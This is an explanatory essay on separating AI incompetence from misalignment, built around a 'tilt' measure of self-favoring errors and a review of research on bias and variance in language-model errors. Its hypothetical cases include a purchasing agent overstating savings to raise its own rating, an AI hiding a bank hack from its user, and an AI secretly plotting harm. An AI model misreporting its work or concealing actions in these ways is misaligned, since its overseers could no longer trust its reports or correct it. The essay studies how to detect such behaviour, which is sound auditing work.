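# Self-favoring errors as the line between AI incompetence and misalignment

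## Trying, failing and approximating

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and works out its own actions along the way, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". People now use agents to write code, look things up and buy things, and the agents make mistakes. Sometimes the agent was trying to serve the person it works for and fell short, but sometimes it may have been working toward something else.

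The right response to an error depends on whether it comes from incompetence or misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) address plain mistakes with ordinary engineering. They propose testing the system, making it more capable, keeping it away from decisions with extreme stakes and deploying it in stages. For a misaligned system, they plan better oversight during training, backed by monitoring and access controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Making a misaligned system more capable wouldn't fix it, because it may then pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

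One bad result is seldom enough to tell whether an AI is incompetent or misaligned. One proposed criterion is therefore whether its errors, taken together, tend to favor the AI itself. This builds on the older idea that an AI can be trying to help someone and still get things wrong.

### An aligned agent can be wrong

The *principal* is the person or body whose interests the agent should serve. The term comes from economics, where a homeowner is the principal and the broker selling the house is the agent. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, defined an AI as aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The operator here is the principal. By 2021, in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he was calling this property *intent alignment* to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment".

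The key word is "trying", which Christiano models on a human assistant who does their best. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or see the side effect but not realize that the principal would mind it. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned. On Christiano's account, teaching the assistant more about the principal would make them better at the job but no more aligned, because alignment describes their motives, not their knowledge or ability.

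Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes to the store to buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that this AI is trying to do what its principal wants. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the claim is false, because the principal wants oranges and the AI isn't trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the claim is true, because the AI is trying to get whatever the principal wants and has guessed wrong about what that is. Christiano means the de dicto reading, so the AI counts as aligned.

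He grants that the other reading is also defensible. The de dicto reading even covers the choice of whether to ask. An aligned AI weighs how much the fruit matters to the principal, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying a question would be. It can misjudge these too, and stay silent when it should have asked.

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knows quite how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system trained by machine learning is trying to get whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to describe a human as trying to maximize it.

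His warning also applies to a second term, the *proxy goal*, which is what the agent actually pursues, or what its training or rating rewards, when that differs from what the principal wants. Knowing what an agent was rewarded for does not establish what it pursues, but it does suggest which direction of error to check for. If the agent's errors lean toward what was rewarded, that is a finding about the agent, which nobody should assume in advance.

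### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, who later became first author of the DeepMind plan, restated the definition in a comment under Christiano's essay. The usual way to divide the problem of building an AI that does what people want had been to define the desired behavior and then find a way to obtain it. Shah read Christiano as dividing it instead into building an AI that is trying to do what its principal wants (motivation) and making it good enough to succeed (competence). A *competence failure* is then a bad result from an agent that was trying to do what its principal wanted.

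One reason Shah liked this division is that people can already have the right motivation. He could easily picture a human who sincerely tries to help him, but not one who knows how to derive the optimal behavior for his goals. He also expected failures of competence to stay fairly small. If a designer writes down the goal slightly wrong and a powerful system optimizes it hard, the result can be terrible, but a well-meaning system that lacks some skills would probably cause only limited harm. One drawback he listed is that the division is informal, with nothing like the mathematics available for agents that maximize a stated objective.

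Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in these discussions, accepted the split as a way to divide the work but objected to the ranking that came with it. He pointed out that a sincere AI could still give people moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, and that this kind of incompetence might also be urgent. If honest errors can be this serious, the severity of an error is poor evidence about the AI's motive.

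The DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues draws a similar line with a different word. It defines misalignment as the AI *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be false. A mistake is harm that the AI did not foresee. In the plan's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

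A footnote defines "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where the model has learned an "instinctive" bias or where training has taught it to honestly believe that some harmful action is good. An agent can therefore count as misaligned because of a bias or belief it acquired in training, even if it has no hidden plan. Since there would be no lie to catch, an outside observer would have to look for the problem in the pattern of the agent's results.

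### Why an agent has to approximate

Suppose a hospital uses a purchasing agent to buy its supplies. The hospital is the principal, and it wants real savings, meaning the same goods for less money. It rates the agent on the savings the agent reports, so reported savings are the proxy goal. Reported and real savings usually match, since the simplest way to report a saving is to make one. They differ whenever the agent reports a saving that the hospital didn't get.

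Suppose that the hospital needs thirty items, that any of twelve suppliers can provide each one, and that every supplier's discounts depend on what else the hospital orders from it. The agent can't choose a supplier for each item separately. There are 12^30 ways to divide up the order, or about 2.4 × 10^32. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than seven million billion years to check them all. Better algorithms would shorten the search enormously, but the agent has many orders to place and may have only an afternoon for this one.

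Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made the general argument in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), decades before anyone built agents of this sort. A perfectly rational agent, in the classical sense, always acts to get the best expected result from the information it has. They observe that no such agent exists outside trivial settings, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that worked everything out would find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. The agent could first decide which calculations are worth making, but that decision also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

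Their own standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to the whole program rather than to single actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same kind of environment. Such an agent can still choose badly. Its program may stop searching early and, on some orders, miss a better deal that a slightly longer search would have found. Even so, nobody could improve its overall record without giving it a faster machine.

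An agent's *approximation error* is the gap between what it estimates or chooses and what unlimited computation on the same information would give. It arises when the agent has the information but cannot process all of it. If a supplier goes bankrupt the day after the order, and nothing available to the agent suggested it would, the loss is bad luck. The apple-buyer didn't know about a preference, which more computation alone would not have fixed.

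The agent approximates in its reports as well as in its choices. A saving is the difference between what the hospital paid and what it would have paid without the agent. The second figure is hypothetical, so the agent has to estimate it from old invoices, list prices and market trends, as far as time allows, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

A test for whether an agent is trying has to tolerate some error, because otherwise no agent with finite computing power could pass it. It also has to count some failures as not trying, because if every failure counted as honest approximation, an agent could do anything and still pass.

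### The question Christiano left open

Dai had pressed Christiano on this in the discussion below Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, published in the spring of 2018. The post is about whether an AI could safely learn to be *corrigible*, which means roughly to be helpful and to keep the user in control. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank without being detected, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. Christiano called this a competence failure that a capable agent should easily avoid. He would have judged it differently if the AI had hidden the hack *because* it knew that the user would otherwise step in and correct it.

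Elsewhere in the thread, Dai generalized the question. An AI might infer what its user wants by a fixed procedure that works well overall but misses one thing the user would find abhorrent. Christiano would still call this AI aligned, but mistaken about the user. Dai replied that errors vary widely and that there must be some types or severities at which Christiano would stop saying the AI is trying to do what the user wants, though Dai did not know which ones.

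He suggested filling the gap with a formal definition, under which an AI is "X% aligned" if, given infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano rejected this, partly because it describes only how the AI would behave with infinite computation and doesn't cover what happens when someone runs it in the real world. He was willing to call the idealized property "asymptotically aligned" but wanted to keep "aligned" for systems as people actually build them. His objection seems right, especially for approximation. Infinite computing power would remove every approximation error, so a definition that assumes it can't be used to sort the errors that a finite agent makes.

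Christiano conceded that no AI will know every relevant fact about its principal's preferences, so anyone who speaks of aligned AI must have a milder standard in mind, such as a reasonable balance between the burden of asking and the risk of guessing wrong. He wrote that no one had offered a convincing version of that standard, that his own was "clearly imprecise", and that there might be no sharp boundary between success and failure.

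He did name one clear violation, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. The secrecy makes it clear, because the AI would have no reason to hide the plan unless it knew the user objected. The essay with the apples and oranges, which grew out of this exchange and a further conversation between the two men, doesn't say where the line falls either.

Concealment is good evidence when someone finds it. It requires a view of what the agent knew and why it acted, though, and it misses the slant that training leaves behind without any plan. A criterion based on direction asks for less:

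*If an agent's errors fall at random, helping its proxy goal about as often as they hurt it, count them as incompetence. If they lean toward the proxy goal, or against the principal's interest, count them as misalignment.*

Neither Dai nor Christiano proposed this criterion in the thread. It is one possible answer to Dai's question, but only a partial one, because he asked about both types and severities of error and the criterion ignores severity.

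An example with invented figures shows how much that matters. The hospital tries two purchasing agents on the same five orders, and an auditor with unlimited time later works out how much each order really saved.

| Order | Real saving | Agent A reports | Agent B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | $1,000 | $1,300 | $1,100 |
| Syringes | $600 | $350 | $750 |
| Bed linen | $1,500 | $1,400 | $1,550 |
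| Printer paper | $300 | $550 | $420 |
| Disinfectant | $800 | $600 | $880 |
| Total | $4,200 | $4,200 | $4,700 |

Agent A misses by $220 on a typical order, but its errors go in both directions and happen to cancel. Agent B misses by only $100 on average, so a hospital that graded its agents on accuracy would keep B and drop A. However, all five of B's errors raise the figure that determines its rating, so the criterion suggests misalignment in B but not in A. Together, those errors lead the hospital to believe it saved $500 more than it did.

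Five orders are too few to prove anything, and B may not be trying to get a better rating. It may just start from last year's list price every time, in a market where prices have been falling.

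## The criterion stated as a calculation

All five of Agent B's errors raised the savings the hospital saw. To judge whether this counts against B, an auditor needs to know how strongly B's errors skewed toward higher savings and how strongly the errors of an agent with nothing to gain would have skewed that way. The criterion as worded gives neither amount, so the auditor has to turn it into a calculation.

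### Tilt and the honest baseline

Take a single order. Let x be the correct estimate of the saving and let y be the figure the agent reports. The approximation error is e = y − x. The direction, d, is +1 if an overestimate serves the agent's proxy goal and −1 if an underestimate does. When d × e is positive, the error helped the proxy goal, and when it is negative, the error hurt it. The *tilt*, T, is the average of this product over all n orders:

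T = (d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + … + dₙeₙ) / n

B's rating rises with the savings it reports, so d is +1 on every order. Its errors of $100, $150, $50, $120 and $80 give a tilt of $100. A's errors add up to zero, so its tilt is zero. The direction can change from task to task. If the hospital asks B what a newly bought scanner will cost to maintain, a low figure makes the purchase look better, so d is −1 and an estimate $400 too low counts as +$400.

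The auditor has to fix each d before seeing the errors. An example from *Bias*, a book by the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly excerpted in Princeton Alumni Weekly, shows why. Plato suggested that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. Kelly observes that only a philosopher would be expected to give this answer, and that readers naturally suspect Plato of bias. They can do so because they knew his occupation, and therefore which direction his bias would take, before they heard his answer. They also have a rough idea of what other people would have said, which they can compare with his answer.

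The *honest baseline*, T₀, is the tilt that an agent with the same resources and no interest of its own would show on the same task. The criterion counts an agent as misaligned if its tilt, T, exceeds T₀ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the hospital gives a third agent the same invoices and the same afternoon, but rates it on something unrelated to savings. If this agent also starts from last year's list prices and overstates savings by $90 on average, B's $100 tilt exceeds the baseline by only $10. If it shows no tilt, B's excess is the full $100. An honest tilt can also arise without stale prices, because an agent that picks whichever deal looks best will tend to pick one it has overestimated.

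The words "same resources" matter because a careless agent isn't necessarily a self-interested one. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) makes the same allowance for people. It defines a truth-seeker as someone who chooses beliefs as close to the truth as possible, given his information and level of effort. Someone who isn't a truth-seeker also puts substantial weight on other goals. The honest baseline is the tilt of a truth-seeker with the agent's information and level of effort.

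Cowen and Hanson also explain how a tilt can arise without any lying. They write that people who criticize self-serving opinions usually complain that others "honestly believe things that favor them" without sufficient reason. They cite a survey in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Each may have been sincere, and any one of them might have been right, but they couldn't all be right. The error shows up only when someone looks at the answers together, and an auditor would find it in an AI agent the same way.

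### What an agent that wanted accuracy would do

The criterion assumes that honest errors roughly cancel. The best argument for this comes from Robin Hanson's work on agents that err in computing their beliefs. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, and updates them by the rules of probability. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson, 2003) considers agents that want to be Bayesians but have too little computing power.

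Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, contains an early version of the model. In it, an agent's estimate is the exact Bayesian estimate plus an error, and he assumes almost nothing about the errors. He defines the agent's bias as its average error over a set of possible situations. The agent can calibrate by adding a correction to its estimates, and Hanson proves that the correction that minimizes expected squared error brings the average error to zero.

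The reason is short. If the agent adds the same correction, c, to every estimate, then

expected squared error = variance + (average error + c)²

The correction doesn't affect the variance, which is the scatter of the errors around their average. Setting c to minus the average error removes the rest entirely. An agent that learns its reports average $100 too high can subtract $100 from each one without learning anything new about gloves or syringes. Removing the scatter would take more work on each order. So if a lean persists when the agent could easily have found and removed it, it needs an explanation that the scatter doesn't.

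Cowen and Hanson describe a company that works this way. Many of its employees are irrational, but a truth-seeking chief executive controls its official statements, treats the employees' reports as data, and tries to correct for their biases. The corrections will often be wrong, but nobody should be able to predict in which direction.

Hanson's model makes the limits of this argument fairly clear. An agent can't know its exact average error, so it must estimate that too. It also has to use one correction for all the situations it lacks the resources to tell apart. A purchasing agent with a single correction for everything it buys might be right on average but $50 too high on gloves and $50 too low on bed linen. An auditor who looked only at the gloves would find a bias even though the agent was honestly calibrated.

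Hanson's main result is that, under some conditions on how consistent the agents are, two Bayesian wannabes with the same prior can knowingly disagree about something only if they also disagree about an average error. That average is the same whichever possible situation is real, so neither agent's private information bears on it. In principle, then, an auditor could work out B's average error without knowing everything B knew about the glove market. Hanson concedes that computing it exactly would be extremely difficult, so in practice an auditor would estimate it from a sample.

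Hanson's *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002) gives a companion result, that rational agents with a common prior can't publicly anticipate the direction in which others will disagree with them. If the hospital can announce before every report that B's figure will be too high, and B hears this and still reports too high, then B isn't making the best use of what it knows. B's rating may not be the reason, however.

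### Systematic errors that favor nobody

In one example from Hanson's thesis, two agents value a gold coin. They agree on its dimensions and on the price of gold, but they use different approximations of π and neither will calculate it more exactly. An agent that used 22/7 would overvalue every coin by about 0.04 percent, and one that used 3.14 would undervalue every coin by about 0.05 percent. Each agent would always err in the same direction, even if it had no stake in the price.

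Kelly would call errors like these biased. He writes that bias "involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in a review in Public Discourse, 2023). By this definition, a referee who gets calls wrong at random is incompetent but not biased, which agrees with the criterion. Unlike the criterion, Kelly's definition requires only that the errors be systematic, not that they serve anyone.

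A reviewer of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* presses this point with a different basketball referee. When a defender moves sideways into the path of a player with the ball, the rules put the foul on the defender, but this referee always calls it against the player with the ball, and does so equally often to both teams. His errors are completely systematic, yet the reviewer thinks he is plainly incompetent rather than biased. Kelly had already considered similar cases, such as people who consistently mispronounce a word or make the same mistake in long division. He replied that he was offering an *explication*, which captures the theoretically important notion near a word's ordinary meaning and may depart from that meaning at the margins. The reviewer thinks this departure is too large to be marginal.

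The reviewer's distinction is more useful for sorting AI errors, and tilt preserves it. Whichever team we choose, if d is +1 for calls that help it, the referee's mistakes cancel and his tilt is zero. This holds only if his mistakes hurt both teams equally. If the home team runs at defenders twice as often as the visitors do, the same wrong rule produces twice as many bad calls against the home team, so the referee has a tilt toward the visitors although he doesn't care who wins. Subtracting the honest baseline corrects for this, because a neutral referee who had learned the same wrong rule would show the same tilt.

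With that correction, the comparison agent should clearly have the same time, information and computing power as the agent under suspicion. It is less clear whether the two should share habits. If B learned to start from last year's list prices because doing so raised its reported savings in training, a comparison agent with the same habit would hide the self-favoring error the hospital is looking for. It is safer to compare B with an agent that had the same time and invoices but formed its habits without that reward.

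Kelly also distinguishes a non-pejorative sense of "bias", as in a biased coin, from a pejorative one, as in a biased judge. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense, and Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* replies to him and other critics. The calculation doesn't depend on who is right. A tilt is a number, like the frequency of heads, and it supports a criticism of the agent only after the auditor subtracts a suitable baseline.

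### Errors that cost the principal

The verbal version of the criterion counted errors as misalignment if they leaned "toward the proxy goal, or against the principal's interest". These are different quantities, and the second, taken literally, would classify every agent that approximates as misaligned.

Suppose the hospital does best with exactly 100 boxes of gloves. With fewer, it runs short, and with more, some expire. An honest agent that orders 97 boxes one month and 103 the next has erred in opposite directions, but both errors hurt the hospital. Whenever the principal has a single best choice, every other choice is worse, so all of an honest agent's random errors go against the principal's interest. To tell whether an agent's errors are biased against the principal, an auditor has to check whether they do more harm than errors of the same size in random directions would have done.

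With a single quantity and a symmetric cost, an agent's errors can't cost more than random errors of the same size, since three boxes too many cost as much as three too few. The comparison is useful only when some errors of a given size are worse than others. Say the agent orders gloves and syringes, and an error of g in the gloves and s in the syringes costs g² + 4s². Errors of size one in random directions cost 2.5 on average, but errors of that size that always fall on the syringes cost 4. The extra 1.5 measures how far the errors lean against the hospital, whether or not they serve a proxy goal. A saboteur with no other aim could show up in this measure without any tilt toward a proxy goal. But an honest agent might find syringes harder to order, so this measure needs an honest baseline too.

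Neither measure ranks agents by the harm they do. Return to the gloves, and suppose that larger orders earn larger discounts, which the agents report as savings, so that d is +1 for ordering too many boxes. Let the cost of an error be its square, and assume that an agent with no stake would show no tilt. Give the two agents new figures, again invented. Agent A's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 3 boxes. Agent B orders 2 boxes too many on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected cost is the squared bias (here, the square of the average error) plus the variance, which is the squared standard deviation:

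| | Bias | Standard deviation | Expected cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 3 | 0² + 3² = 9 |
| Agent B | +2 | 1 | 2² + 1² = 5 |

The criterion counts B as misaligned and A as merely incompetent, yet B costs the hospital little more than half as much.

The comparison changes if errors accumulate. Suppose surplus boxes carry over from month to month, nobody adjusts for them, and the hospital's cost is the square of its total surplus or shortage. A's errors partly cancel, so after ten independent orders its expected cost is 10 × 9 = 90. B's average surplus by then is 20 boxes, so its expected cost is 20² + 10 = 410. The two agents' expected costs are equal after two orders, at 18 each, and B's is higher from the third order on. Whether the tilted agent does more harm depends on whether the principal bears each error separately or bears their sum.

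### How many errors it takes

An unbiased process can produce a biased result by chance. The reviewer in Public Discourse, for example, imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his philosophical work and getting one that exaggerates its importance. Auditors see only outcomes, so they need many of them to judge whether the process is biased.

The simplest test is to count how many errors favored the agent and compare the count with what a fair coin would produce. If 15 of 20 errors favor the agent, the probability of a count at least that high from a fair coin is about 0.02. Many researchers would treat that as good evidence that the agent's errors lean in its favor. Detecting a smaller lean takes far more data. The table gives the number of errors an auditor needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real lean, using a test with a 5 percent false positive rate.

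| True share of errors in the agent's favor | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 23 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

These figures assume a baseline of 50 percent. If an honest agent on the same task would err in the favorable direction 65 percent of the time, it would reach 15 or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so that count would be weak evidence. An auditor who has to measure the baseline also needs a second sample. Distinguishing 55 percent from 50 then takes about 1,230 errors from each agent, for a total roughly four times the number needed when the baseline is known.

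These calculations also assume that errors are independent. All five of B's errors favored it, which would happen only one time in 32 if each error were equally likely to go either way. But if all five came from the same old price list, they are closer to one observation than to five. Selection also matters, because if the hospital tried thirty honest agents on five orders each, it would have about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one with five errors in its own favor.

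Counting errors also doesn't account for their size. An agent that made ten errors of $500 in its own favor and ten of $50 against itself would pass a coin-toss test perfectly, even though its errors favored it by an average of $225 per order. The average would reveal the tilt, but a few very large errors can dominate it, so it makes sense to look at both the count and the average.

### Where the direction comes from

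The most serious objection to the criterion is that it may be circular. An auditor who doesn't know an agent's goal might try to infer it from the agent's errors. If the agent overestimates delivery times, the auditor concludes that it wants deliveries to look slow. Every overestimate then serves the goal the auditor has just assigned, so the tilt is positive by construction. The same method would imply that the agent that uses 22/7 for π wants coins to look valuable and that the student with the long-division habit wants the wrong quotient, so no consistent error could count as incompetence.

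The LessWrong essay *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* shows how natural the inference is. It argues that because human disagreements are persistent and predictable, at least one participant behaves "as if they have some other goal than getting to the truth". The essay calls this a functionalist criterion, meaning roughly that it classifies people by the effects of their behavior, whatever they consciously intend. This is a reasonable way to notice that something other than accuracy is shaping an opinion. But the coin agent also behaves as if it had another goal, so the criterion needs some way to tell a goal from a bad approximation.

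The auditor can answer this objection by identifying the proxy goal from evidence other than the errors. The hospital knew before B reported anything that it would rate B on reported savings. For a trained AI system, the auditor could use the reward in training, the formula people use to score its work, or the commercial interests of the company that runs it. The auditor writes down each d from this evidence before looking at the errors. B's errors could then turn out to lower its rating, so finding that they raise it is informative.

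The figure of 0.02 for 15 errors out of 20 also assumes that the auditor wrote down one direction beforehand. If the auditor would have reported a lean either way, the probability is about 0.04. If the auditor tries five unrelated candidate goals and keeps whichever fits best, an agent with no lean will reach 15 out of 20 on at least one of them about 10 percent of the time. Collecting a second batch of similar orders removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because incompetence can also produce repeated errors, as when a student with a faulty method of long division makes the same mistake on the next worksheet.

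Because the goal is fixed from outside, the auditor can test only for goals that somebody has thought to name. This is a limitation because, as Christiano warned, a system might not be trying to get whatever its training rewarded, and inferring its goals from its behavior is a hard problem in its own right. Finding no tilt toward reported savings would be some evidence that B isn't chasing its rating. It would be little evidence about whether B favors one supplier, and testing for that would require a separate set of directions.

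### An agent that makes no errors by its own lights

On given information, an estimate of a saving has one correct value regardless of anyone's goal, but the correct choice depends on whose goal it is meant to serve. Suppose a new purchasing agent orders exactly 112 boxes of gloves every time, because that number maximizes the discount it can report. With unlimited computation and the same goal, it would still order 112. Its approximation error, tilt and variance are therefore all zero when measured against its own best choice, but it errs by 12 boxes every time, always toward its proxy goal, when measured against the hospital's best choice of 100.

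For choices, then, the error has two parts:

choice − principal's best = (choice − agent's best) + (agent's best − principal's best)

The first part is the agent's approximation error, judged by its own goal, and the second is the gap between that goal and the principal's. More computing power shrinks only the first part. An auditor who measured only that part would give a perfect score to an agent that pursued the wrong goal without error. The criterion therefore has to measure error relative to the principal's best choice, even though some of the errors it counts then don't come from limited computation.

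The calculation also has to specify whether the principal's best choice depends on what the principal really liked or on the information the agent had. Christiano's apple-buyer would be wrong on every trip by the first standard, but it made no error by the second. The second standard is the right one if honest ignorance should not count as misalignment, but it requires the auditor to decide what the agent knew.

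That question still arises for choices, even though looking at the direction of errors seemed to avoid it. An order of 112 boxes might be a sensible reserve if the hospital never told its agent how much stock it liked to keep, but not if the agent had a memo asking for no more than 100.

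## Random and consistent errors measured in language models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Working through a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they repeatedly gave language models the same science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and compared the results. A mistake that appears in only some runs looks like noise, but one that appears in every run needs some other explanation.

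### A survey about coherence

The phrase comes from an earlier essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the paper. He noticed that many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would also be very *coherent*, meaning that its behavior would serve a single well-defined goal. He doubted this because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly undermine their own aims.

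To test his doubt, he recruited 14 people with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them together listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, and none of them knew his hypothesis. The entities ranked as smarter tended to rank as less coherent, and this held among living things, organizations and machine learning models.

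The survey measured opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. His raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he suggested that they might have mistaken well-motivated actions they didn't understand for incoherent ones. One LessWrong commenter took the argument of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* to assume that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That assumption looks false, since people harm many animals that the raters would have called more coherent than people.

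The essay's most useful idea for judging errors is in a footnote. An AI that fails because it pursues the wrong goal should show a large bias in its behavior, while one that fails because it is a "hot mess" should show a large variance. Researchers can measure bias and variance, but they can't measure coherence in general.

### Splitting the error on one question

Statisticians usually define bias and variance by imagining that someone trains a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead took one trained model and ran it repeatedly on the same task. Its answers differ from run to run because a language model chooses its words partly at random. On the two general multiple-choice tests, the researchers also varied the solved examples in the prompt. They then split the average error in two:

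error = bias² + variance

They call the second part's share of the total *error-incoherence*:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means that the model never departs from its average behavior, so its errors are fully consistent. A score of 1 is interpreted to mean that every error is inconsistent.

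The squared-error version is the easiest to work by hand. Take a question with four options, of which A is correct, and write each answer as a list of four probabilities. The correct answer, y, is (1, 0, 0, 0). Let f be the model's answer on one run and let m be its average answer over all runs. Then

average of |y − f|² = |y − m|² + average of |f − m|²

where the bars mean that we square the difference for each option and add up the four squares. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Here are four imaginary models:

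| Behavior over many runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of the four at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always gives each option 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that always picks B is off by 1 on both A and B, so its squared bias is 1² + 1² = 2. Its variance is 0 because it never changes its answer.

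The guesser's average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives a squared bias of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Each guess is as far from that average as the correct answer is, so the variance is also 0.75. The guesser favors no option, but half its error still counts as bias because bias here means the distance between the average answer and the correct one.

The model that gives every option 25% has no more information about the answer than the guesser, but its output shows that uncertainty. All of its error counts as bias. Hägele and colleagues mostly had the commercial models give probabilities on these tests, so that the models could express uncertainty. A model that accurately reported the same uncertainty on every run would therefore have scored as perfectly coherent in its errors.

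The last row is the biggest problem for using the score to detect self-favoring errors. This model's only mistake is picking B, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9. When a model only chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer, the squared-error score equals the share of runs it gets right. Suppose B is a shortcut that improves an agent's rating, and the agent takes it on one run in ten. Every error would favor the agent, but the score would still attribute 90 percent of the error to variance. Error-incoherence includes the variation between right and wrong answers, so a high score doesn't show that the wrong answers differ from one another.

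For multiple-choice tests, the paper's main results use another version of the split, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The bias is the correct answer's divergence from the model's average answer, and the variance is the average divergence of single runs from that average answer. The average answer is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers report qualitatively similar results with the squared-error version.

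### The tasks and the models

Bias is a distance from a target, so the researchers chose tasks on which they could say exactly what the target was.

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers difficult science questions | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers general-knowledge questions | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 reported software problems, using tools | Code that passes every unit test |
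| Model-written safety questions | Says how it would act, for example if someone wanted to disconnect it | The option labeled as aligned |
| Imitating an optimizer | Predicts successive steps toward the lowest point of a function | The lowest point |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. All are *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to their blog post, the researchers ran the experiments in summer 2025, so the results don't cover the much stronger models that companies have released since. For the optimizer task, they trained their own small networks.

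Each language model answered nearly every question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs used ten different sets of solved examples, with three runs for each. A test of whether 30 runs were enough, using 100 runs of o3-mini on GPQA, showed that the averages over all questions settled at around 30. The estimates for individual questions did not necessarily settle, because more runs kept producing rare answers. An auditor examining one particular decision would therefore need more than 30 runs of it.

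Software tasks required a different score, a list of ones and zeros showing which unit tests the code from each run passed. Failures counted as bias if the code failed the same tests on all 30 runs, and mostly as variance if it failed different tests each time.

### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for all of the commercial models and for Qwen3. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On SWE-bench, where they measured length in actions, it rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest, and less steeply for o4-mini, which started higher. On GPQA, error-incoherence had nearly the same level and slope for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

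Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. But making more mistakes doesn't necessarily raise error-incoherence, at least in the squared-error version. If a model wavers between the right answer and one wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy, so harder questions would lower it if nothing else changed. This contradicts one LessWrong commenter's argument that the result was trivially obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. A more plausible explanation is that a model's few errors on easy questions are mostly fixed false beliefs, whereas on hard questions it is often unsure and answers differently each time.

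The researchers then divided each model's runs on the same question at the median length. They found much more incoherence among the longer runs, while accuracy was about the same in both groups. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes variable errors. Another LessWrong critic pointed out that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, whereas a long argument can make more of them look plausible. The longer runs' answers would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them.

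Another experiment also suggests that length may be a symptom. With a larger *reasoning budget*, a setting that lets models think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning in itself made errors more variable, error-incoherence should have risen. Perhaps a run becomes long because the reasoning has already gone wrong, but the experiments didn't test any mechanism.

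### Mixed results for larger models

The results for model size are less clear. With Qwen3 on MMLU, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, a trend the paper describes as noisy. In the same test on two other model families, larger Gemma3 models also made less consistent errors on the hardest questions, but larger Llama3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

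Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend when they trained networks with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

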